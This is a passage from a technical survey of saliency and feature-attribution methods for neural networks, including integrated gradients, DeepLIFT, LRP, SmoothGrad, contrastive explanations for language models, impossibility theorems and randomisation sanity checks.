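If we read exp(S_c) as proportional to how common an image is within class c, the logit gradient points towards images that are more typical of the class, even where their typical features are shared with other classes. On this reading, logit maps look sensible to the extent that the network has learned what images of each class look like.

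To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had a training term that improved the implied model of the images, one had a term that worsened it, and a third had a penalty on large logit gradients. They then replaced the least salient pixels with the image's mean value and measured accuracy, which should stay high if those pixels matter little. The maps from the improved and penalised networks did best, and those from the worsened network did worst. The improved and penalised networks' maps were even better than the ordinary network's own maps at finding the pixels that were unimportant to the ordinary network.

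This is fair evidence that the quality of logit maps depends on something other than classification, since the ordinary network was the most accurate of the four, at 78.0%. It doesn't establish why ordinary networks have useful maps. Under the same interpretation of the logits, the ordinary network scored noisy images as more typical than real ones, and Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why training would produce any match. They advise avoiding logit gradients, or using them only on networks trained with one of the two helpful terms.

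Other experiments measured how differently the logit and the probability change in practice. Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?*, proposed subtracting the other classes' explanations from the target's, weighting each by that class's share of the probability among the other classes. When the explanations are logit gradients, the result is the gradient of the target's log-odds. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the tests on nine pre-trained ImageNet networks. They changed each pixel by at most 0.003, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction given by the sign of a gradient. Following the logit gradient raised the logit, while following the log-odds gradient, or the target's logit gradient minus that of the strongest other class, raised the probability and the accuracy.

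Subtracting the average gradient of all the other classes had much the same effect as subtracting nothing. It would have removed any shift common to all 1000 logits, so these networks probably have no large common shift. The target's gradient overlaps mostly with the gradients of its few closest competing classes. The extreme case in the shared-shift objection therefore looks unrealistic for ordinary networks, but a milder version is common, where a pixel can support a class and its main competitor equally.

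The effect is easy to see on bird species, which often share most of their features. Eriksson and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heat map from gradients at a late layer, on photographs where the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. The logit maps for the top two species looked much alike, while the contrastive maps were almost complementary. The second species started with an average of 29% of the pair's combined probability. When the researchers blurred everything except the regions that supported it, its share rose to 46% with the logit map and 76% with the contrastive one. The contrastive map has an advantage in this test because it is designed to target that share, but the size of the gap still shows that the logit map did little to separate the two species.

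### This word rather than that

A language model has tens of thousands of classes, and most of them are wrong for reasons that have little to do with the question being asked. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary methods usually attribute the prediction mostly to the word just before it, here "from". That word matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it supports "crying" or "walking" just as much.

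Yin and Neubig subtract the model's output for an alternative word, called the foil, from its output for the target word, and take the gradient of the difference. They score each input word by either the sum of the gradient's absolute values or the inner product of the gradient with the word's embedding. In one example, the salient word is "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

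The difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, because the shared normalising term cancels. Its gradient with respect to the normalised final hidden state is the difference between the two unembedding vectors. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) uses this identity as a starting point for steering. If "France" has the vector (1, 2) and "Spain" has (3, 1), the direction that favours "France" over "Spain" is (−2, 1). The subtraction removes anything the two vectors have in common, such as a part that marks the names of countries.

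To test whether contrast finds the right evidence, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". The evidence for "herself" is "Katherine". They ranked the input words by saliency, divided 1 by the rank of the highest-ranked evidence word, and averaged the results, so a method that always ranks the evidence first scores 1. For gender agreement in GPT-2, the size of the gradient scored 0.48 without contrast and 0.81 with it.

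The results for that measure are more mixed across all eleven grammatical patterns with published scores. Contrast helped on seven and hurt on four. In those four, the evidence was almost always the word right before the target, which ordinary maps tend to highlight anyway. Random scores are also hard to beat in short sentences. With or without contrast, the gradient's size beat them on only six of the eleven patterns. Yin and Neubig found that, for most of their methods, contrast helped more when the evidence was farther from the target. Contrast seems most useful for removing the influence of the nearest word.

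They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, in 4000 trials. The students were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with gradient times embedding, and 65.6% with the contrastive version. The overall gain from contrast was about 1.5 percentage points, at the edge of statistical significance. When GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, the students were close to chance with or without an explanation.

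For classifiers with few classes, contrast may add little. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) argued for using it there too, because explaining why a model labels someone a dentist rather than an accountant takes different evidence from explaining why it chooses dentist rather than surgeon. But Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, compared contrastive and non-contrastive explanations on four text-classification datasets and found that the two largely agreed and matched the words people marked as important equally well. This fits the idea that contrast helps when a single score mixes grammar, topic and meaning, as a next-word score does.

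A contrastive map depends on the foil, so the foil has to fit the question being asked. The choice need not be very exact, because similar foils often produce similar maps. Yin and Neubig grouped 10,000 foils by their maps and found that similar words were often in the same group. When the target was "he", for example, female pronouns formed a group. If there is no obvious foil, the log-odds is a reasonable default, since it compares the target with all its rivals, weighted in proportion to their probabilities.

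The raw logit has a further drawback for methods that divide up the score. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) report in *Every Component Is a Lookup* that the target word's logit in GPT-2 is often around −100. A constant offset doesn't affect the gradient, but a method that divides the whole score among the input words must divide the −100 too. In their test of one such method, the shares summed to a negative number on 99.5% of sentences and the heat map came out inverted. They instead use the logit minus the average over the vocabulary or, where there is a natural alternative word, the target's logit minus that word's. The logit can also move in the opposite direction from the probability, so they check their maps by deleting words and recording the probability.

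### Answers of several tokens or several spellings

Many answers are longer than one token, and the simplest approach is to score only the first token. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) did this for the words of a story, using the second token when the first was an empty string left over from a space. This approach can't distinguish answers that start with the same token. If the model splits "New York" and "New Delhi" at the space, both start with "New", so the difference between their first-token scores is zero.

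The log-probability of the whole answer avoids this. It is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

log p(answer) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

When a class name has several tokens, the gradient of their summed log-probabilities is the sum of the gradients for each token. Each token's gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so uncertain tokens contribute more. After "Kuala", a model is nearly sure of "Lumpur", so "Lumpur" adds almost nothing and the gradient reflects the choice of "Kuala", which is usually what the researcher wants.

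Averaging logits instead gives every token the same weight. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, do this to find the attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) that retrieve an answer from a long text. They measure how far each head's output points along the unembedding vector of each correct token, and average over the answer. To remove contributions unrelated to the relevant passage, they subtract the part that comes from the rest of the text. Disabling the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B cut its score for overlap with the correct answers from 0.401 to 0, while disabling those chosen by the best competing method cut it to 0.292. So raw logits can work well, at least with a comparison that cancels the common part.

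For two long answers, the contrast is the difference between their summed log-probabilities. Jafari and colleagues note that it reduces to a fixed difference of unembedding vectors only at the token where the answers first diverge, because after that the model's input is different for each answer. Dividing each sum by its number of tokens only rescales the gradient of a single answer, but it changes the direction of the contrast's gradient when the answers differ in length.

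The answer's earlier tokens are also inputs to the later ones, and can receive much of the attribution. In Nguyen's experiment, the tokens the model had already generated received 29% of the total attribution and the question only 25%. The question's smaller share does not show that it had little effect on the answer. To find out which parts of the prompt led to the answer, Nguyen holds the generated tokens fixed and attributes only to the prompt.

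Several spellings of one answer, such as "Paris" and "paris", call for adding up probabilities. If A is the set of acceptable tokens, the log-odds of the set is

log Σ_{k in A} exp(S_k) − log Σ_{k not in A} exp(S_k)

Suppose three tokens have logits (2, 1, 0), and the first two are the capitalized and lowercase spellings of the same answer. Their joint probability is 0.91, and the log-odds of the answer is 2.31. The gradient of the log-odds is 0.73 ∇S₁ + 0.27 ∇S₂ − ∇S₃, which gives the likelier spelling more weight. Differentiating the log-probability of the first token alone would count the second as its main competitor, and the map would largely show which inputs favor the capitalized spelling over the lowercase one.

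A set can also stand for a category. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-2 sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any ending above 32 is valid. Their target was the average unembedding vector of the valid endings minus the average of the invalid ones. This gives the difference between the two groups' average logits, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change it. However, each average gives a very unlikely ending as much weight as the most likely one.

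## Sensitivity and contribution

A saliency map shows how a class score would respond to small changes in the input. People also read it as showing which parts of the input produced the score, but that is a different question.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* illustrates the difference between sensitivity and contribution with two investments whose joint value after ten years is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an investor deciding where to put the next dollar should choose the second investment. If the investor has already put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, however, the first supplies $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second only $10,000. Ranking the investments by sensitivity (the derivatives) therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by contribution (the dollar amounts).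 Contributions also depend on a baseline, which here is investing nothing.

### Saturation

In a nonlinear network, the derivative can be zero for an input that produced the entire output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1, a flattening called saturation. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, which is correct as a measure of sensitivity because a small change in x doesn't change the output. But it is badly wrong as a measure of contribution, because raising x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

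Deleting inputs one at a time has the same weakness. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a two-input network equivalent to y = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂). At (1, 1), the output is 1 and both derivatives are zero. Setting either input alone to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 reduces it to 0.

Two numbers, one for each input, can't fully describe this. If each input's number equals the effect of removing it, both numbers are 0, but removing the pair has an effect of 1. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* proves more generally that attributions from one-at-a-time deletion and the four gradient-based methods it studies match the effect of removing every possible subset of inputs only if the model behaves linearly. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023)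 proposes giving numbers to groups of inputs, so the pair could get a single 1. A method that gives each input its own number has to split the joint effect somehow, and the methods below split it differently.

### Gradient times input

The simplest method multiplies each derivative by the value of its input, xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ. For the investments, this gives the correct contributions of $105,000 and $10,000.

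In a ReLU network without biases (the constants added to the weighted sums), the products of each input and its gradient always add up to the score. Within a linear region the score is S = w · x + b, where w is the gradient, and b is zero if the network has no biases. With biases, the sum of the products differs from the score by b. For example, the two-unit network from the introduction has S = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 4 near (2, 3). At (2, 3) the products are 6 and 12, which add up to 18, while the score is 14.

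In the saturation example, the product is 2 × 0 = 0 and b accounts for the whole output of 1, so multiplying by the input does not help. Biases also make the product jump suddenly. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single ReLU with a bias of −10, whose output is max(0, x − 10). The product is 0 just below x = 10 but 10.01 at x = 10.01, where the output is only 0.01.

Smilkov and colleagues note that when the gradient is multiplied by the input, an input of 0 always gets an attribution of 0. If black is coded as 0, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. The products often look sharper than plain gradients, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of this sharpness may come from edges in the photograph.

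### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues get around flat regions by averaging the gradient over many inputs. They choose a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image, and follow the straight line from the baseline to the input x. The attribution to each feature is its change from the baseline times its average derivative along the line:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

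In the saturation example with a baseline of 0, the line passes through the points 2α as α goes from 0 to 1. The derivative is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the input's change of 2 gives 1, the whole output. In the version with two inputs, each input gets 0.5.

Software approximates the integral by averaging over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to get within 5% of the exact value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1000.

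The attributions add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because the integrals add up all the changes in the score along the line. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness makes the size and sign of an attribution meaningful. Completeness also provides a simple check on whether the computation used enough points. The saturation example has only one input, so completeness alone determines the attribution. The example therefore shows that the method can assign credit even when the score is flat around the input, but it does not test how the method divides credit among several inputs.

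Sundararajan and colleagues defended the method with axioms because they could not find an experiment that separated the faults of an attribution method from those of the network or of the altered images. Besides completeness, they require the following:

- **Sensitivity (a):** if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different scores, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. The plain gradient breaks this axiom at x = 2. Completeness implies it.
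- **Sensitivity (b):** a feature that never affects the score gets zero.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.
- **Linearity:** the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their attributions.
- **Symmetry preservation:** two features that are interchangeable in the function, and equal in both the input and the baseline, get equal attributions.

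Other paths from the baseline to the input satisfy most of these axioms, but the straight line is the only single path that preserves symmetry. Averages over several paths can satisfy all the axioms. One such average is taken over the paths that switch the features from their baseline to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order. For the function min(x₁, x₂), a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line. The average over orders gives each feature 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each proof that singles out integrated gradients fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

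Completeness is also weaker than it may sound, because it constrains only the signed sum of the attributions (*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, 2025). For a score difference of 1, attributions of 100 and −99 satisfy it, as do attributions of 0.5 and 0.5.

### The choice of baseline

In the saturation example, a baseline of 0 gives an attribution of 1, and a baseline of 1 gives an attribution of 0. A baseline of −1, where the output is −1, gives an attribution of 2. All three are correct because each compares x = 2 with a different baseline.

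Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with no signal and a score near zero. For text, they replace each word's embedding with a vector of zeros. No real word has this embedding, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. With a black image as the baseline, black pixels get no attribution because they do not differ from it, so the black ball again disappears from the map.

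Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing the baseline by deciding what to measure differences against. For DNA sequences, they used the background frequencies of the four letters, or averaged the results over shuffled copies of the sequence. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) treats the need to choose as a possible advantage, since choosing a baseline makes the question explicit. It also warns that an average state of a physical system may never occur, and that even a line between two realistic states can pass through unrealistic ones. Gradients at those unrealistic states may have little to do with how the model responds to real data.

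Another approach averages over many baselines. *FRInGe* (2026) describes Expected Gradients, which typically draws them from the training data. Some researchers have instead used image generators to bend the path so that it stays close to realistic images. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) tested the path and the baseline separately. It found that curved paths brought no consistent improvement and that straight lines from many baselines of random noise worked best overall. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one baseline, but it also combines answers to different questions. In the saturation example, averaging over baselines of 0 and 1 gives 0.5, which is not the answer for either baseline.

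### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, computes contributions relative to a baseline with a single backward pass. It first runs the network on both the input and the baseline. In the backward pass, it replaces the derivative of each nonlinearity g with the ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input:

(g(z) − g(z′)) / (z − z′)

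In the saturation example with a baseline of 0, x increases from 0 to 2, so the ReLU's input 1 − x goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The ratio of the output change to the input change is (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = 0.5. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so the overall multiplier is also 0.5. Multiplying it by the change of 2 in x gives a contribution of 1.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), introduced by Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, starts with the score and passes it backwards. In its basic form, each unit j divides its share Rⱼ among its inputs in proportion to their parts of its weighted sum zⱼ:

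Rᵢ = Σⱼ (wⱼᵢ xᵢ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

Implementations add a small constant ε to the size of the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *What is relevant in a text document?* explains that the shares in each layer are meant to add up to the score.

In the two-unit network at (2, 3), the score of 14 is 2P + Q with P = 5 and Q = 4, so P contributes 10 and Q contributes 4. P is the sum 2 + 3, so its 10 splits in proportion into 4 for x₁ and 6 for x₂. Q is the sum 2 + 6 − 4, so its 4 splits into 2 for x₁, 6 for x₂ and −4 for its bias. The totals are 6 for x₁ and 12 for x₂, the same as gradient times input.

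*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* explains why the basic LRP rule matches gradient times input in a ReLU network. The rule amounts to replacing the derivative of each nonlinearity g with g(z)/z, and for a ReLU this ratio equals the derivative, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) uses this match as a shortcut, since gradient times input can be computed without division or ε. The basic rule therefore does not fix saturation in a ReLU network, although Sundararajan and colleagues grouped LRP with DeepLIFT as a remedy for it.

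| Method | What replaces the derivative | Multiplied by | f at x = 2, baseline 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | nothing | nothing | 0 |
| Gradient times input | nothing | x | 0 |
| Basic LRP | g(z)/z at each nonlinearity | x | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | the average derivative along the line | x − x′ | 1 |
| DeepLIFT | the ratio of changes at each nonlinearity | x − x′ | 1 |

Basic LRP can fail in another way with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function that equals 0.5 at zero. At z = 0.01, the ratio g(z)/z is about 50 while the derivative is about 0.25, so a few inputs can receive nearly all the attribution.

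DeepLIFT often comes close to integrated gradients at a fraction of the cost, but its result depends on how the network computes its function. Take two networks, simplified from an example by Sundararajan and colleagues:

A = max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1)
B = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − x₂)

For nonnegative inputs, A and B always have the same output. At (3, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for A and (2, −1) for B, because ratios of finite changes do not obey the chain rule. DeepLIFT can also lose completeness when a network multiplies two activations, as attention does in a transformer.

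### Noise and smoothing

Saturation makes a gradient too small to reflect a contribution. Separately, the gradient may vary erratically between nearby inputs, in which case it measures sensitivity only within a tiny neighbourhood of the input.

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) took untrained ReLU networks with one input, one output and 200 units per layer, and computed the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs. Neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives in a network with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the derivatives looked like white noise.

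They also proved that the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is 1/2ᴸ after L layers, which is about 0.001 for ten layers. A gradient is a sum over paths through units that are on. In each layer, half the units are on for a typical input and a quarter are on for both inputs, so each layer halves the fraction of paths that the two gradients share. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the decline greatly. With a normalisation step as well, the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L.

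These results are about untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering. Shattering is therefore a plausible but unproven cause of speckled saliency maps. Smilkov and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they recorded rapidly changing pixel derivatives in a trained network.

Their remedy of averaging over noisy copies is called SmoothGrad. With n copies, the formula is:

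SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇S(x + εₖ)

The noise εₖ in each copy comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With many copies, the result approaches the gradient of a blurred score, which is the average score of the noisy copies. SmoothGrad therefore still measures sensitivity, but over a wider neighbourhood. This reduces the effect of tiny ripples. If a score contains the ripple 0.001 sin(10,000x), noise with σ = 0.001 covers more than a full wave, so the ripple's effect on the slope averages out almost completely.

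Smoothing does little to fix saturation. At x = 2 in the saturation example, noise with σ = 0.3 moves only about 4 of 10,000 copies into the sloping part below x = 1, so the average gradient is about 0.0004. Larger noise would move more copies there, but the average gradient would then describe inputs less like the original.

Smilkov and colleagues found that a σ of 10–20% of the range of pixel values usually gave the best maps, although the ideal level varied between images. They also got cleaner maps by adding noise during training. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that some noisy copies contain impossible pixel values, such as a brightness below black, and that the gradients at these copies add noise to the map.

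### The impossibility theorem

Users often take a positive attribution to mean that raising a feature would raise the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for an important group of methods, which includes integrated gradients, this inference has no general guarantee. Their theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear:

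- **Complete:** the attributions add up to the model's output at the input minus its average output over the baselines.
- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP, which averages the effect of including a feature over combinations of the other features, also meets both conditions.

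The theorem also assumes that the baselines include values of the feature outside the neighbourhood the user cares about, and that the class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

Under these conditions, for any behaviour near the input and any attribution value for the feature, some model has both. A user therefore can't reliably distinguish two behaviours from the attribution alone. For any decision rule, the worst-case probabilities of correctly recognising each behaviour add up to at most 1, the same total as for a coin toss.

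In an example with one feature, the input is x = 2, the neighbourhood runs from 1.5 to 2.5, and the baseline is 0. Each model is linear between 0 and 1.5.

| Model | Formula near x = 2 | f(0) | f(2) | Attribution | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 4 − x | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| C | x | 4 | 2 | −2 | 1 |

With one feature, any method that satisfies completeness gives the attribution f(2) − f(0). Models A and B have the same attribution, but increasing x raises the output of A and lowers that of B. Models A and C are identical near x = 2 but have opposite attributions. Similarly, in the saturation example, integrated gradients gives x an attribution of 1 even though small changes in x have no effect.

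The gradient column is right about all three models. The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can reliably distinguish a nearly flat model from a clearly sensitive one if the changes are small enough. It has no such guarantee for larger changes, and complete and linear methods have none however small the changes are. In their tests on trained networks, integrated gradients and SHAP mostly performed about as well as guessing, while the gradient did better on some tabular data but not on images.

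The theorem is about the worst case, and training may rarely produce models as awkward as B and C. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this by averaging over a very simple family of functions, axⁿ − x with a random coefficient a. For suitable baselines, a complete and linear attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the derivative between a quarter and half of the time. This makes the problem look less contrived, though these functions are much simpler than a trained network.

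The theorem also does not invalidate the attributions as statements about contribution. The output of model A at x = 2 is 2 higher than at the baseline. The mistake is to use that difference to predict the effect of a small change.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest answering such questions by running the model on altered inputs. Suppose the output can never change faster than the input, and a user wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01. By their formula, five random trials detect this at least 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and a similar test for ten features together takes about 20,000.

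### Later theoretical work

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) shows that gradients can also be uninformative. It calls an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model might predict at other randomly drawn inputs, beyond what the prediction already reveals. If the model could be any differentiable function, the gradient is uninformative, because changing the function in a tiny region around the input can give it any gradient there without affecting its predictions at the other inputs. Limiting how fast the gradient changes prevents this, but limiting the gradient's size does not.

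Such a limit makes the gradient useful over a known distance. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, the change in score it predicts for a step of length r is off by at most βr²/2. With a derivative of 4 along the step and β = 2, a step of length 1 raises the score by between 3 and 5. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest supplementing explanations with information about stability. They set a low standard, counting an explanation as informative if it narrows the possible predictions in even a tiny region, and they developed the theory for tabular data rather than images.

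Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, criticise the axioms instead. They show that any attribution method satisfying completeness, linearity and a version of sensitivity (b) must equal the gradient times the difference from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the methods also respond continuously to changes in the model, the model's curvature limits the remainder, so these methods must nearly agree on nearly linear models. The result is much weaker for sharply bent functions, and in the saturation example the remainder is the entire attribution of 1. Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity, and build attributions for complex models from attributions for functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside.

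Correlated features cause a different problem, because equally good models can rely on them to different degrees. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete (without ties) at once. Averaging over many trained models restores stability but no longer orders the features within a correlated group.

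*Explainable AI needs formalization* objects that gradients, LRP, integrated gradients and SHAP can all give credit to a feature that has no statistical relation to the target. Suppose x₁ is the target plus some noise and x₂ is the noise alone. The best model is x₁ − x₂, which uses x₂ to cancel the noise, so its derivative with respect to x₂ is −1 even though x₂ is unrelated to the target. The attribution correctly shows that the model depends on x₂. It would mislead only someone who wanted to learn what the target itself depends on, such as a doctor looking for signs of a disease.

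## Do saliency maps show what the network uses?

The impossibility theorem describes how badly attributions can mislead in the worst case. Since 2018, researchers have also tested how saliency maps behave on trained image networks. Nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary photograph, so most of these tests are indirect. Researchers replace the network and check whether the map changes, delete the salient pixels and check whether accuracy falls, or build images in which they know where the evidence is.

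Looking at a saliency map is not enough to tell whether it shows what the network uses. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared several kinds of map with the output of an edge detector, a classical filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. The edge detector involves no neural network, yet its output looked strikingly like some of the maps.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

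Adebayo and colleagues computed a saliency map with a trained network, replaced learned weights with random ones, and recomputed the map for the same image. They started at the output and randomised one more block of layers at a time until no learned weights remained, which took 17 steps for the ImageNet classifier Inception v3. They also randomised single layers, and repeated the test on smaller networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes.

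Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, but guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, even when every weight was random. A map that looks the same for a trained network and a random one can't help anyone find a fault in the trained one.

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of the network were randomised, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution stayed similar. But with signs included, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both methods multiply the gradient by pixel values, so the image stays visible in the map whatever the gradient is, especially for MNIST digits, whose background is zero.

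In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. On new images, these networks were no more accurate than chance. Their plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the true labels. Their guided backpropagation maps changed too, but still marked most of a digit as positive evidence, and a reader could easily have taken them for sensible explanations.

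Even a true gradient can trace edges without the network having learned anything. Take a convolutional network with a single 3-by-3 filter, whose score is the sum of the ReLU outputs. The derivative for a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby units are on. In a uniform region, the same units are on around every pixel, so the derivative is constant. At an edge, different units turn on, which changes the derivative. An outline in a gradient map may therefore come from the architecture.

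### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the correct map may be the same for a trained network and a random one. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so both maps could reasonably highlight it. They therefore designed tasks for which the correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one, they placed two small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and always took the label from the photograph in a particular group of five classes. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on this task to about 77% accuracy. In the examples they show, its guided backpropagation map highlighted only the espresso, while the maps for a random network and for one without the fine-tuning highlighted both photographs. Plain gradients also passed this test.

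These examples show that guided backpropagation can depend on the weights, and they count against the idea that it merely reconstructs the image. But the evidence is a set of example pictures, with no numerical comparison. The practical problem also remains for ordinary photographs, because if a map looks the same for a working network and a broken one, we can't use it to tell them apart.

The measure of similarity matters too. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined SSIM, a standard index of how alike two images are. For two patches A and B, one of its factors is

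(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances, σ_AB is the covariance and C is a small constant. Let both variances be 0.1 and C be 0.001. Two maps of unrelated noise have zero covariance, so the factor is 0.001/0.201, or about 0.005. For two clean maps with a correlation of 0.5, it is about 0.5. The noisy maps therefore seem far more sensitive to the weights, although they contain no information about them. Plain gradients are noisy, so part of their good score may come from the noise.

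Randomising only the upper layers also preserves some of the network's behaviour. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no choice of upper layers can make the score depend on it, so a faithful map should leave it dark both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, which has residual connections, and found that the 1000 class scores remained clearly correlated with the originals. Large activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, but those in one group are ten times as large, and each group is summed using random weights. When the large group's total is positive, the small group's total exceeds it only about 3% of the time.

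These arguments explain some similarity after partial randomisation. They don't fully explain why guided backpropagation maps stayed similar after every layer was randomised, since the lower layers no longer had their learned weights.

Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation result with a different test on 1000 ImageNet photographs. They replaced the 30 regions with the highest average attribution with blurred copies and recorded how far the predicted probability fell. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP did much better than plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients, which is almost the reverse of the randomisation result. They conclude that randomisation can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. They also describe a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who found that integrated gradients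 passes the randomisation test if the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions.

Researchers have since revised the test. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes one version that reduces noise by sampling and another that avoids the biased similarity measures. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses the original procedure on 565 ImageNet photographs but leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' objection. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) extends the test to pretrained vision transformers. It randomises ten layers and scores each method by 1 minus the absolute correlation between the maps. Unrelated noise would also get nearly the highest score on this measure.

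Randomising the weights may itself add noise to gradients. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that maps changed with the weights for every method it tested that leaves the backward pass unmodified. It suggests that random weights make the network's function less smooth. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient, which seems right for plain gradients. Their maps depend on the weights, but the brightest pixels don't necessarily matter most.

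### Removing pixels and retraining

If a map finds the pixels that matter, deleting them should lower the network's accuracy. But an image with missing pixels is unlike the training data, and that can lower accuracy too. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the fall came from the unfamiliar images and not from lost information.

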